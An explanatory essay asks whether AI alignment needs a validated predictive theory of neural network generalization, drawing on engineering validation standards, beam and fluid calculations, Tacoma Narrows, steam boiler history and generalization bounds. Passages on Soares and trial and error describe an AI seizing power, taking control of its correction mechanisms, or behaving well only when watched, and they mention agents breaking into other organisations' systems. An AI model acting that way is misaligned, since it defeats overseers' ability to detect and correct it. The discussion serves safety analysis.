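# Can AI alignment be engineered without a validated theory of how neural networks generalize?

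## What does the claim say?

According to the claim, developers cannot engineer AI alignment until they have a validated theory of how neural networks behave under new conditions, and until then they can only try things and check the results. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. People in the field disagree about whether this work can be engineering in the ordinary sense, and much of the disagreement is about prediction. A structural engineer can calculate how far a steel beam will sag under its load before ordering the steel. Developers of a language model (a neural network that produces text, like those behind chatbots) cannot make a comparable calculation of how it will behave in an unfamiliar setting. They have to build the model and observe it in that setting or an imitation of it.

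### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it, its parameters or weights. Training sets those values. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break the process into four ingredients. The architecture is the form of the function, f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output that depends on the parameters θ. The data are examples, usually inputs paired with the outputs that the developers want. The task is a score, the loss L(θ), which is high when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones. Finally, the learning rule nudges the parameters so that the loss falls. In its simplest form it reads:

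θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the rule moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training starts from random parameters and repeats this step many times. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target output is the next word or word fragment.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand examples of helpful and polite replies. It is one of the main ways developers try to align a network.

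Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can write down the update equation exactly and record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions and no one has so far found a simple description of natural data. A structural engineer can solve the governing equation for the answer, but outside a few simplified cases, a developer can get the final weights only by running the equation to the end, which amounts to building the network. The weights are then a very long list of numbers, and working out from them what the network will do with a strange request is a separate problem.

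Generalization is how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. In-distribution inputs come from the same source as that data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from a different one. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customers' billing questions and holds back a thousand questions from the same inbox. The error rate on those thousand is a fair estimate of the error rate on the next thousand, as long as the inbox stays the same. If the company then connects the model to its refund system and lets it run overnight unmonitored, the inputs come from a different distribution that nobody has specified, and the old error rate is no longer guaranteed to hold. For large language models, it can be hard to tell whether a request is out-of-distribution because their training text covers so much.

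*The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), a conference abstract, describes the goal of alignment as AI systems that "act consistently with human values even when unmonitored", and calls alignment poorly understood. Human values are a broader target than the intentions of developers and users, and the two can conflict, since a user may intend harm. For prediction, the important phrase is "even when unmonitored", because measurements taken elsewhere have to carry over to settings where nobody is measuring.

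### What engineers mean by a validated model

In engineering, a model is a calculation or simulation that stands in for a real thing, and engineers check it in two ways. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, defines verification as determining that the computer model accurately represents the underlying mathematics and its solution. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. In other words, engineers check whether the program solves its equations correctly, then whether those equations are the right ones for the job.

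In the beam example, an analyst verifies the simulation by dividing the beam into finer and finer pieces and checking that the answer converges. If the beam is fixed at one end, the simulation may treat the clamp as perfectly rigid, which is easy to write as an equation, but according to the leaflet no laboratory has such a clamp. A program can therefore solve the equation correctly and still get the sag of the real beam wrong. Finding the size of that error requires loading a real beam.

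ASME's full standard on the subject is its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which it reaffirmed in 2025. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation in almost the same words as the leaflet. NASA wrote the first version partly in response to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard also defines some terms that matter for neural networks. Uncertainty, in its most direct sense, is the amount by which a calculated value may differ from the true one. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with measurements. The domain of validation is the region of inputs over which the model's results compare well with the reference data or theory.

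In its handbook to the standard, NASA (2026) explains that commercial aviation can reduce the risk of relying on models through hours of flight testing in real operating conditions. NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can hardly test that way, so it depends on models more than most industries do. Alignment is more like NASA's situation than like bridge-building, because the conditions of most concern are also the hardest to test in.

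The handbook's working rules mostly guard against self-deception. The team should set its acceptance criteria before validation testing begins, because existing results or a shortage of money can bias its judgement of what is good enough. It should also hold some data back from tuning and use it to check the tuning. ASME and NAFEMS also want experimenters to withhold their results until the modellers finish their simulations. Modellers who have seen the results tend to tune towards them, and agreement then shows only that the model can reproduce the experiment.

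A validated model can still be crude. NASA gives the example of a simulation that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays deliver when other parts of the station shade them. It simplifies the station's geometry and accounts for little of the light reflected from nearby hardware. But its results agreed well with telemetry and video from orbit across the arrays' full range of operating conditions, so it counts as validated for that use. A theory of neural networks likewise would not have to describe everything about them to count as validated.

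These definitions and rules boil down to four tests. A forecast is engineering-grade if:

- it comes before the system exists;
- it carries a stated error;
- it names its domain of validity, the range of conditions within which measurements have shown the model to predict with a known error;
- it has held up on cases that played no part in fitting the model.

The list is a summary, and neither NASA nor ASME sets it out in this form. Requiring the forecast before the system is built also goes beyond their documents. The leaflet requires only that modellers predict before they see the measurement, and the space station's arrays were already in orbit when NASA made the comparison. But engineers want models largely to decide what to build, so they need the forecast first. A predictive theory is a model that gives a quantitative forecast of a system's behaviour from its design, before the system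 exists. The claim about alignment requires one that passes all four tests.

The word "validation" has two other uses that can cause confusion here. Machine-learning practitioners score a network on a "validation set" of held-back examples, which measures how an existing network performs but doesn't validate a theory about it. Engineers sometimes use a neural network as a fast substitute for a slow physics simulation, and NASA wants such a network to pass the same credibility checks as any other model. NASA's handbook adds that the standard may apply less to chatbots and similar tools, for which it recommends criteria from the AI field. In alignment, the network is the thing being engineered, and what's missing is a validated theory of how it generalizes.

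### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the claim becomes a short argument:

1. Alignment concerns what a system does under conditions unlike those of its training and testing.
2. Nobody can forecast that conduct in a way that passes the four tests.
3. Developers can therefore learn it only by measurement, after training.
4. Alignment therefore cannot yet be engineered as bridges are.

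Alignment concerns new conditions almost by definition, and few people dispute this outright. One could object that the training data of large models is now so broad that truly new situations are becoming rare. If so, the problem is smaller, though the remaining situations would probably include the unmonitored and high-stakes ones that originally worried people.

Theorists themselves support the premise about forecasting. Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory will come, as their title shows, and already call it learning mechanics. Yet they write that the training and application of large models "remains more alchemy than science", that practitioners found their methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Their paper aims to recruit young theorists, so it benefits from having an unsolved problem to offer. Still, fourteen specialists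 arguing that a theory is coming would be unlikely to leave out one that already existed. People dispute how far the premise reaches. Researchers can already forecast some properties of a network before training it, chiefly its average loss, but whether they will be able to forecast its conduct is an open question.

The step to "only by measurement" is too quick. Researchers can also try to identify the mechanisms inside a trained network, which is called mechanistic interpretability, or study a small network and extrapolate to a larger one. Mechanistic interpretability still happens after training. Extrapolation is an attempt to forecast, so the four tests apply to it as they do to any other forecast.

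Most of the disagreement is about the conclusion, which as worded is only that alignment differs from bridge-building. The stronger conclusion that alignment cannot be engineered at all requires the further premise that only a predictive theory gives good enough grounds for relying on a system. People who reject that premise can point to builders who succeeded without theory, to extensive testing, or to designs that stay safe even when one component fails. People who accept it tend to think that we won't be able to learn from repeated failures of a sufficiently capable AI system the way engineers in other fields learned from theirs.

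### Soares's version

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, takes the second view. Posting as So8res (2023), he writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, failed, and moved on. He says developers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand the minds that result. He expects these minds to pursue odd correlates of their training signal instead of the goals their developers intended. He thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are quite dim without a science of artificial minds.

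He describes such a science fairly specifically. Researchers would write small programs by hand to do things that previously required training, and they would identify strange exploits and edge cases in advance. The second requirement is close to demanding a forecast before the measurement. But the argument in steps doesn't require a theory of cognition. A theory of behavior would pass the four tests even if it didn't explain the inner workings, much as the gas laws give the pressure in a tank without tracking any molecule. The post also relies on argument and analogy, with no measurements, and it gives no error or domain of validity for its expectation about what trained minds will pursue.

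His three obstacles make his position more pessimistic than a call for more theory. He thinks that understanding a network well enough to aim it would also show people how to make it more capable, and probably sooner. Regulators would have trouble telling real solutions from fake ones because, without mature theory, no one can rank one team's report of how rarely its model says offensive things against another's report that its model cannot yet deceive people. In other fields, engineering standards help regulators assess such claims. ASME (2026) presents its own standards as a way to make simulation results defensible in regulatory decisions as well as in design.

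The remaining obstacle is that even a validated theory could fail under untested conditions. Newtonian mechanics passed every available test for a very long time, but it fails near the speed of light. Soares argues that a theory of AI cognition would face its decisive test when a system first had a real chance to seize power, a condition that no laboratory can fully reproduce. Relying on the theory then would be what NASA calls use outside the domain of validation. NASA accepts that exploration and research sometimes require such use, and advises engineers to widen the domain with further validation tests at every opportunity. Soares doubts that anyone could run another test after a failed first attempt.

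## Do engineers need a validated theory before they build?

Engineers can often work without a full theory if they have a formula that people have checked over the range of conditions where it will be used. Some of these formulas follow from physical laws, and others are curves fitted to measurements. Predicting how a steel beam will behave is the textbook example of using physical laws.

### One beam, worked in full

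Suppose a steel beam rests on two supports 6 m apart, with its ends free to tilt, and a machine weighing 20 kN (about two tonnes) stands in the middle. Engineers call this a simply supported beam with a central load. To predict how far it will sag, they need two more numbers. Young's modulus, E, is the stiffness of the material, which is 200 GPa for steel. The second moment of area, I, measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending. This beam is 0.3 m deep and has an I of 8 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴.

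Each support carries half the load P. At a distance x from the left-hand support, up to the middle, the bending moment (the turning effect that the beam has to resist) is therefore Px/2. In beam theory the curvature at any point equals the bending moment divided by EI. Writing y for the downward sag and y″ for its second derivative, which stands in for the curvature, gives

EI y″ = −Px/2

The sag is zero at the support, and by symmetry the slope is zero at the middle. Integrating twice with those conditions gives EI y = PL²x/16 − Px³/12, where L is the span. Setting x = L/2 gives the sag at the middle:

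δ = PL³/48EI = (20,000 × 6³) / (48 × 200 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0056 m

The beam will sag 5.6 mm. The bending moment at the middle is PL/4, or 30 kN·m, and the stress is greatest at the top and bottom faces, 0.15 m from the centre line:

σ = (30,000 × 0.15) / (8 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 56 MPa

Ordinary structural steel yields, or starts to bend permanently, at about 250 MPa. The load could rise to more than four times its planned value before that happened.

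Three assumptions bound the domain of validity, and the engineer can check each of them on paper:

- The steel is elastic, so it springs back when the load comes off. The check is to compare 56 MPa with the yield strength, which the steelmaker measures by pulling samples until they stretch permanently. Above a load of about 89 kN the outer faces yield and the formula no longer applies.
- The deflection is small. Using y″ for the curvature is accurate only while the slope is slight. The steepest slope, at the supports, is PL²/16EI, or 0.0028 radians, which puts the curvature wrong by about one part in 100,000.
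- The beam is slender. The formula covers bending and leaves out shear, the sliding of neighbouring slices of the beam past each other. This beam is 20 times as long as it is deep, and for a typical I-shaped section of that size shear adds roughly 0.2 mm, or 3 per cent. If the span were only 1.5 m, shear would add about half as much again to the bending sag, and the formula alone would mislead.

The beam's own weight adds about 0.4 mm, but the supports matter more. If they clamped the ends rigidly, the sag would be a quarter as large, so the engineer has to find out how the beam will be supported. The engineer can then make a forecast and state its error. The value of E comes from pulling small samples in a testing machine, not from fitting the theory to beams, so loading a real beam is a fair check on the theory. Engineers have loaded a great many beams over the years, so the forecast passes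 all four tests.

### Formulas that engineers use without deriving them

Fluids are much harder to analyze than steel. As Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* recounts, people built and improved ships for millennia before anyone wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in the 19th century. Mathematicians still haven't settled some basic properties of those equations, and there is a million-dollar prize for doing so.

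Engineers can get useful forecasts from the equations without solving them. If they rewrite the equations for air or water in units of an object's own length and speed, the fluid's properties survive only in a single combination, the Reynolds number:

Re = ρUL/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, μ its viscosity, U the speed and L the length of the object. Two objects of the same shape at the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow around them, whatever their size. A small model can therefore stand in for a large object even when nobody can calculate the flow pattern.

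To match the Reynolds number of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a one-fifth scale model in the same air needs a wind of 100 metres per second. Drag grows with frontal area and the square of speed. The model's smaller area divides the drag by 25 and the faster wind multiplies it by 25, so the force on the model equals the force on the car. A one-tenth scale model would need a wind of 200 metres per second, which is more than half the speed of sound. Air compresses noticeably at that speed, so the match fails, and the engineer knows this before running the test. Researchers would like scaling laws to let a small neural network stand in for a large one in much the same way.

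In fatigue, engineers have even less theory. Metal that carries a load again and again can crack at stresses far below yield, and the usual formula for the growth of the crack is Paris's law, after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

The left-hand side is how much the crack length, a, grows per loading cycle. ΔK combines the swing in stress with the square root of the crack's length. Engineers find the constants C and m by repeatedly loading notched samples and measuring the cracks, not by deriving them from the metal's atomic structure.

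Suppose workers lift the machine on and off the beam, so that the stress at the bottom swings between 0 and 56 MPa, and the bottom flange has a 5 mm crack at its edge. With typical constants for structural steel (m = 3 and C = 6.9 × 10⁻¹², for growth in metres per cycle), the crack takes about 1.5 million loadings to reach 20 mm. Doubling the load divides that number by eight. Real fatigue lives scatter widely around such figures. The law also fails at both ends of its range, since cracks grow almost not at all when ΔK is very small and faster than the formula predicts when the part is close to breaking. Aircraft engineers still use it to schedule inspections close enough together that a crack too small to find at one should not become dangerous before the next, with a margin for the scatter.

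Turbulence models are further still from first principles. The swirls in the air around an aircraft are far too small and numerous to compute one by one in routine design work, so engineers usually calculate the average flow and represent the swirls as extra viscosity. In the widely used k–ε model the extra viscosity is

μₜ = ρC_μk²/ε

where k is the energy in the swirls and ε is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. The model's creators set C_μ at 0.09, and chose four other constants, largely from simple flows such as the turbulence that dies away behind a grid and the layer of air beside a flat wall. Engineers trust the model in flows similar to those. On a wing close to stalling, where the air breaks away from the curved surface, the standard version tends to keep the air attached for too long, and engineers switch to another model or to a wind tunnel.

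Of these three, the turbulence model is most like a trained neural network, because its constants come from data and it works best on flows similar to that data. Fluid engineers have decades of published comparisons that show which flows are similar enough, but developers of language models have no comparable guide to which inputs are similar enough to their training data.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

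A theory's past success does not protect a design that moves beyond the cases in which the theory worked. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. The state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* traces the design to the "deflection theory", which engineers in Austria had developed for concrete arches. Leon Moisseiff adapted it to suspension bridges for New York's Manhattan Bridge of 1909. Its central principle was that the weight of the deck and cables already made a bridge strong enough against traffic and wind. The calculations treated wind only as a sideways push. Designers could therefore leave out much of the deep steel framework that had stiffened older decks, saving hundreds of tons of steel, and they began to build longer, lighter and narrower bridges.

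Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer, had first designed the Tacoma bridge with a stiffening truss 25 feet (7.6 m) deep. The federal agency that was to pay 45 per cent of the cost made the state hire Moisseiff as a consultant. He replaced the truss with solid steel girders 8 feet (2.4 m) deep and said his changes would cut the estimate from $11 million to $7 million.

| Bridge | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Depth to span | Width to span |
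|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 1,280 m | 7.6 m | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 701 m | 3.4 m | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Eldridge's design | 792 m | 7.6 m | 1:104 | 1:67 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built (1940) | 853 m | 2.4 m | 1:350 | 1:72 |

The finished deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge heaved in the wind for months, and the bridge was nicknamed Galloping Gertie. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, reconstruct its last morning. The deck moved up and down until a few minutes after ten, then suddenly began to twist. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor who was there to study the motion, timed the twisting at one cycle every five seconds. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell, and nearly all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car. The Washington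 State Department of Transportation links the change from heaving to twisting to a metal band that slipped on the north cable at mid-span, dividing the cable into two unequal lengths.

Newspapers and physics textbooks blamed resonance, in which regular pushes arrive in time with an object's natural rhythm. Engineers have since rejected this. The deck did shed vortices (swirls of air) at regular intervals, but according to *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* they came about once a second, which is five times too fast. The usual explanation now is that the deck's own twisting drew energy out of a steady wind. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to an equation for the angle of twist, θ:

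θ″ + (b − a₁)θ′ + Ω²θ = 0

The term b is damping, the energy that the structure loses as it moves, and a₁ is the wind's contribution, which depends on wind speed. Ω is the natural frequency of the twist. The size of the twist changes over time as e^(kt), where k = (a₁ − b)/2. While a₁ is smaller than b, k is negative and any twist dies away. Once a₁ exceeds b, each twist is larger than the last, and this growth doesn't depend on the timing of gusts. If k were only 0.01 per second, for example, the twist would double about every 70 seconds.

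The wind can start adding energy to a bridge deck's twisting at a modest speed. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2006), analyse a model by the engineer Allan Larsen in which vortices drift across the deck at a quarter of the wind's speed. In this model, the wind begins to add energy when a vortex takes exactly one twisting period to cross. For a deck 12 m wide with a period of five seconds, that happens at just under 10 metres per second, a fresh breeze. Larsen's model agrees with wind-tunnel data around this critical speed but departs from it in stronger winds, so it too has a limited domain of validity.

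Specialists still disagree about details. According to STRUCTURE magazine, vortices caused the bridge's milder vibrations in service but did not cause its failure. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) argues that no purely aerodynamic explanation fits both the bridge's dimensions and the wind-tunnel results, and proposes a new nonlinear model of the structure instead.

Moisseiff's design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fully met the accepted theory of its day, according to WSDOT, and he said he was completely at a loss to explain the collapse. The theory was sound enough for what it covered, and engineers still use it, but it left out the effect of wind on a deck that is already moving. The omission did little harm on heavier and stiffer bridges, so their success made the theory look safer than it was for a light, narrow one. Storms had destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension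 bridges between 1818 and 1889, but designers in the 1930s blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

Engineers corrected their methods mostly through experiment. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes how they tested models in a wind tunnel at the University of Washington and gave the 1950 replacement bridge a deeper, wider truss, slots in the deck to let air through, and hydraulic dampers. The US government now requires a wind-tunnel test for the design of any bridge built with federal money. Engineers have built long suspension bridges for decades without agreeing on exactly why the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, which counts against any demand for a complete theory. But without similarity laws, they could not use a small model's motion to predict how a full-size bridge will move.

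### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued about their own lack of theory in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht won an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. In his acceptance talk, Rahimi declared that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, *LeCun vs Rahimi*, 2017). He complained that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but understood few of them. One example was batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works extremely well, but he and Recht said the field did not know why.

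Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, found Ali Rahimi's use of the word "alchemy" for machine learning insulting and his message wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was natural, because theorists study simple things until a complicated one becomes important in practice. He also thought it was dangerous to insist on theory. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared their turn to methods with proofs to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light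 is better there. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* accepts this criticism where the goal is practical, but defends starting with the most tractable problems when the goal is understanding.

The follow-ups narrowed the dispute a good deal. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that their call for rigour was more about better experiments than mathematical theory. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. They noted that researchers adjust a network's design until the standard training method can fit it. A better optimizer can then lower the error on the training data but raise it on the test data, so researchers can't improve one part of the system without considering the rest.

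Rahimi and Recht also revised their view of one of the talk's examples, a training run that failed after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. They accepted that this was a software bug and so a weaker example than their others. It's also a good example of what they were asking for, since a simple check explained the failure without any theorem.

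In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and called the problem one of teaching, because newcomers saw entire models working and had no small, well-understood pieces to learn from. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and sped researchers up. According to the news article *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results.

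So neither side wanted researchers to stop building until a theory arrived, and LeCun also called for better understanding. He was defending the field's methods of invention and wasn't discussing safety, so his reply is relevant to alignment mainly through its historical examples. The aeroplane supports Rahimi and Recht's case about as well as it supports LeCun's. The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift, but in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested more than a hundred model wings in it before they flew under power. The steam engine is a harder test for LeCun's argument, because its failures killed people.

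### What steam boilers cost

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, compared early steam engines with computers in an article that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Her account of James Watt only partly fits the idea that practice comes before theory. The chemist Joseph Black discussed his discovery of latent heat with Watt, and Leveson thinks growing scientific knowledge led to Watt's main patents. Still, Watt's engines were running long before anyone stated the laws of thermodynamics.

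Those engines used steam at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because of the danger of explosion, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler was easy to calculate. It is roughly pr/t, the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. At ten atmospheres, a boiler with a radius of 0.6 m and a wall 10 mm thick has a stress of about 60 MPa. If rust eats away half the wall, the stress doubles. But engineers didn't know enough about how pressure built up inside a working boiler, how fast the metal decayed or what set off an explosion. They fitted safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler got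 too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson attributes this to poor understanding of boilers and to designers who assumed operators would be careful. The operators had little training, and some overrode the safety devices to get more work done.

The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years studying explosions, with the US government's first research grant for technology. Its reports disproved popular ideas about steam and set out guidelines for building boilers. Congress passed an effective steamboat law in 1852, and accidents fell but didn't stop. The explosion of the steamboat Sultana in 1865 is still the worst maritime disaster in US history, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The law also left out boilers on land, which outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one, according to an 1869 estimate in Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*.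 An insurer's records for 1880, in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions in the United States, with 259 people killed. ASME gives 159 explosions for the same year, so the count is uncertain.

By 1905 physicists had understood thermodynamics for half a century, and engineers in every industrial country could read about it. Boiler explosions that year killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes Britain's low figure to the high standards it began enforcing in the late 19th century. The two countries had different numbers of boilers, but it is hard to explain a 27-to-1 ratio in deaths by that difference alone.

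In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts adopted a set of boiler rules as law in 1908, according to Design World, although many companies objected to any government interference and some opposed limits on steam pressure. ASME published its first national code in 1915, a 114-page book of rules for design, manufacture and inspection. All Canadian provinces and 49 US states have since written parts of the code into law. Such rules keep boilers within the range where engineers can rely on simple formulas such as pr/t and the measured strength of the metal, and inspectors find boilers that are no longer in that range because of rust.

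LeCun is right that people built useful steam engines before they had the theory. Much of the later safety came from experiments, rules and inspection. But more than a century passed between the first high-pressure engines and the ASME code, and thousands of people died in the meantime. Leveson accepts that trial and error is a time-tested way to gain engineering knowledge, but says it is very slow. She thinks rudimentary knowledge was enough for low-pressure engines, while safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation.

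### When trial and error works

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, with building the steam engine near the easy end. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks alignment belongs at that end if the only task is to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect.

Critics of the comparison reply that trial and error works only when the builders survive a failure and can try again, someone notices the failure, and they can learn from it what to change in the next design. A boiler explosion could kill everyone on a steamboat, but it left other people free to build a better boiler, and nobody could overlook it. Learning what to change was harder. The lead plugs were an attempt to apply the lessons of earlier explosions, but they didn't work because engineers were wrong about the causes until somebody ran experiments.

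A very capable AI system with the wrong goals might meet none of these conditions. If it took control of whatever people needed to correct it, they would not get a second attempt, which is Soares's worry about relying on an untested theory. If it behaved well whenever it expected someone to be watching, developers might not notice anything wrong. And what they had learned from weaker systems might not carry over. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, which by some accounts he later ran into a wall. Decades of experience with stationary steam pumps had taught engineers nothing about brakes.

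Defenders of trial and error answer that most AI failures so far have met all three conditions. Chatbots have insulted users and invented facts, users have complained within days, and developers have retrained the models and tried again. Even the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems came to light and led to changes. Developers also have some control over how survivable the next failure is, because they can increase a system's abilities in small steps and restrict its access to anything important.

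Leveson recommended small steps for safety-critical software, whose scientific foundations were also weak. She contrasted two computerised systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of code, simple enough for engineers to check by several methods. The British one had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many for the best checking techniques of the time. AI developers could also take small steps, but they have mostly scaled up quickly instead.

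The defenders' record is also biased, since it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The known failures were survivable partly because people had not yet given these systems control over much. The critics can't measure their side of the case either, because their expectation that failures will stop being survivable is a forecast about systems that don't exist, with no stated margin of error. If developers listen to the critics and the critics are wrong, useful technology arrives late, as neural networks did when researchers dropped them for a decade. But developers may not get another trial in which to correct the error if the defenders are wrong about a sufficiently powerful system.

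## What can theory predict about a network before it is trained?

Theorists were trying to calculate how well a trained system would do on new data long before neural networks became useful. Their classical results, called generalization bounds, set an upper limit on the error rate, but for modern networks this limit is usually too high to be informative. Practitioners have had more success fitting formulas to measurements. These formulas predict a network's average loss well but reveal very little about how it will behave.

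### The classical bound

Suppose someone picks a classifier before looking at any data, then tests it on n examples drawn independently from one source. Its true error is the chance that it misclassifies a new example from that source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on the n examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²).

Training picks the classifier after seeing the data, so it may pick one that fits those examples by luck. The theorist therefore has to allow for every classifier that training could have picked. If there are |H| of them, the chance that any one is off by more than ε is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

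true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. Choosing δ = 0.05 adds only 3 to that. With 60,000 training examples, the size of the standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits, the added term is √(22,200,000 / 120,000), or about 13.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous, meaning that every possible error rate satisfies it. Bringing the added term down to 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion examples, or a network with only 54 parameters. But networks with a million parameters typically misread fewer than 2 per cent of new MNIST digits.

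Theorists had subtler measures than a raw count. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. One experiment showed that these measures don't help either.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network correctly labelled every training image and up to 89 per cent of new ones. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network still matched every training label, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet,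 a much larger collection, a network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, training method and number of examples, so a bound that depends only on those must give the same figure for both. To hold for the random labels, the bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points, which makes it useless for the real ones. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's result can change when one example changes, because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels.

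The usual precautions against memorizing did not explain the result either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. The network could have memorized the real data too, so something must lead training to solutions that carry over to new images. A training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. How much this bias helps depends on the data, and it could not help with the random labels because they had no pattern to carry over.

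In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter went further, constructing examples where uniform convergence bounds fail even when they cover only the functions that training produces. A uniform convergence bound, such as the classical one, limits the gap between training error and true error for a whole set of functions at once. In one example, a network learns to tell apart points on two nearby spheres in a high-dimensional space, and it classifies new points well. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the corresponding place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new dataset looks like an ordinary random sample, but the network gets nearly all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover samples like that one, so it comes out close to 1 even though the true error is small. The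 title includes "may" because these are constructed cases.

### Compression bounds

Theorists have since obtained bounds that do rule something out, mostly within a framework called PAC-Bayes. In this framework, they give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1, and replace ln|H| in the classical bound with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give the classical bound. If functions with short descriptions get more weight, however, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits, times ln 2. The added term for the million-parameter network would then be 0.1 if the network could be compressed to about 1,700 bits.

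Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network on MNIST in 2017, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The first non-vacuous bounds for language models came in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), but they required compressing the models so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues avoided such severe compression in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) by counting tokens (words or word fragments) as data points instead of whole documents. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they needed much less compression and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

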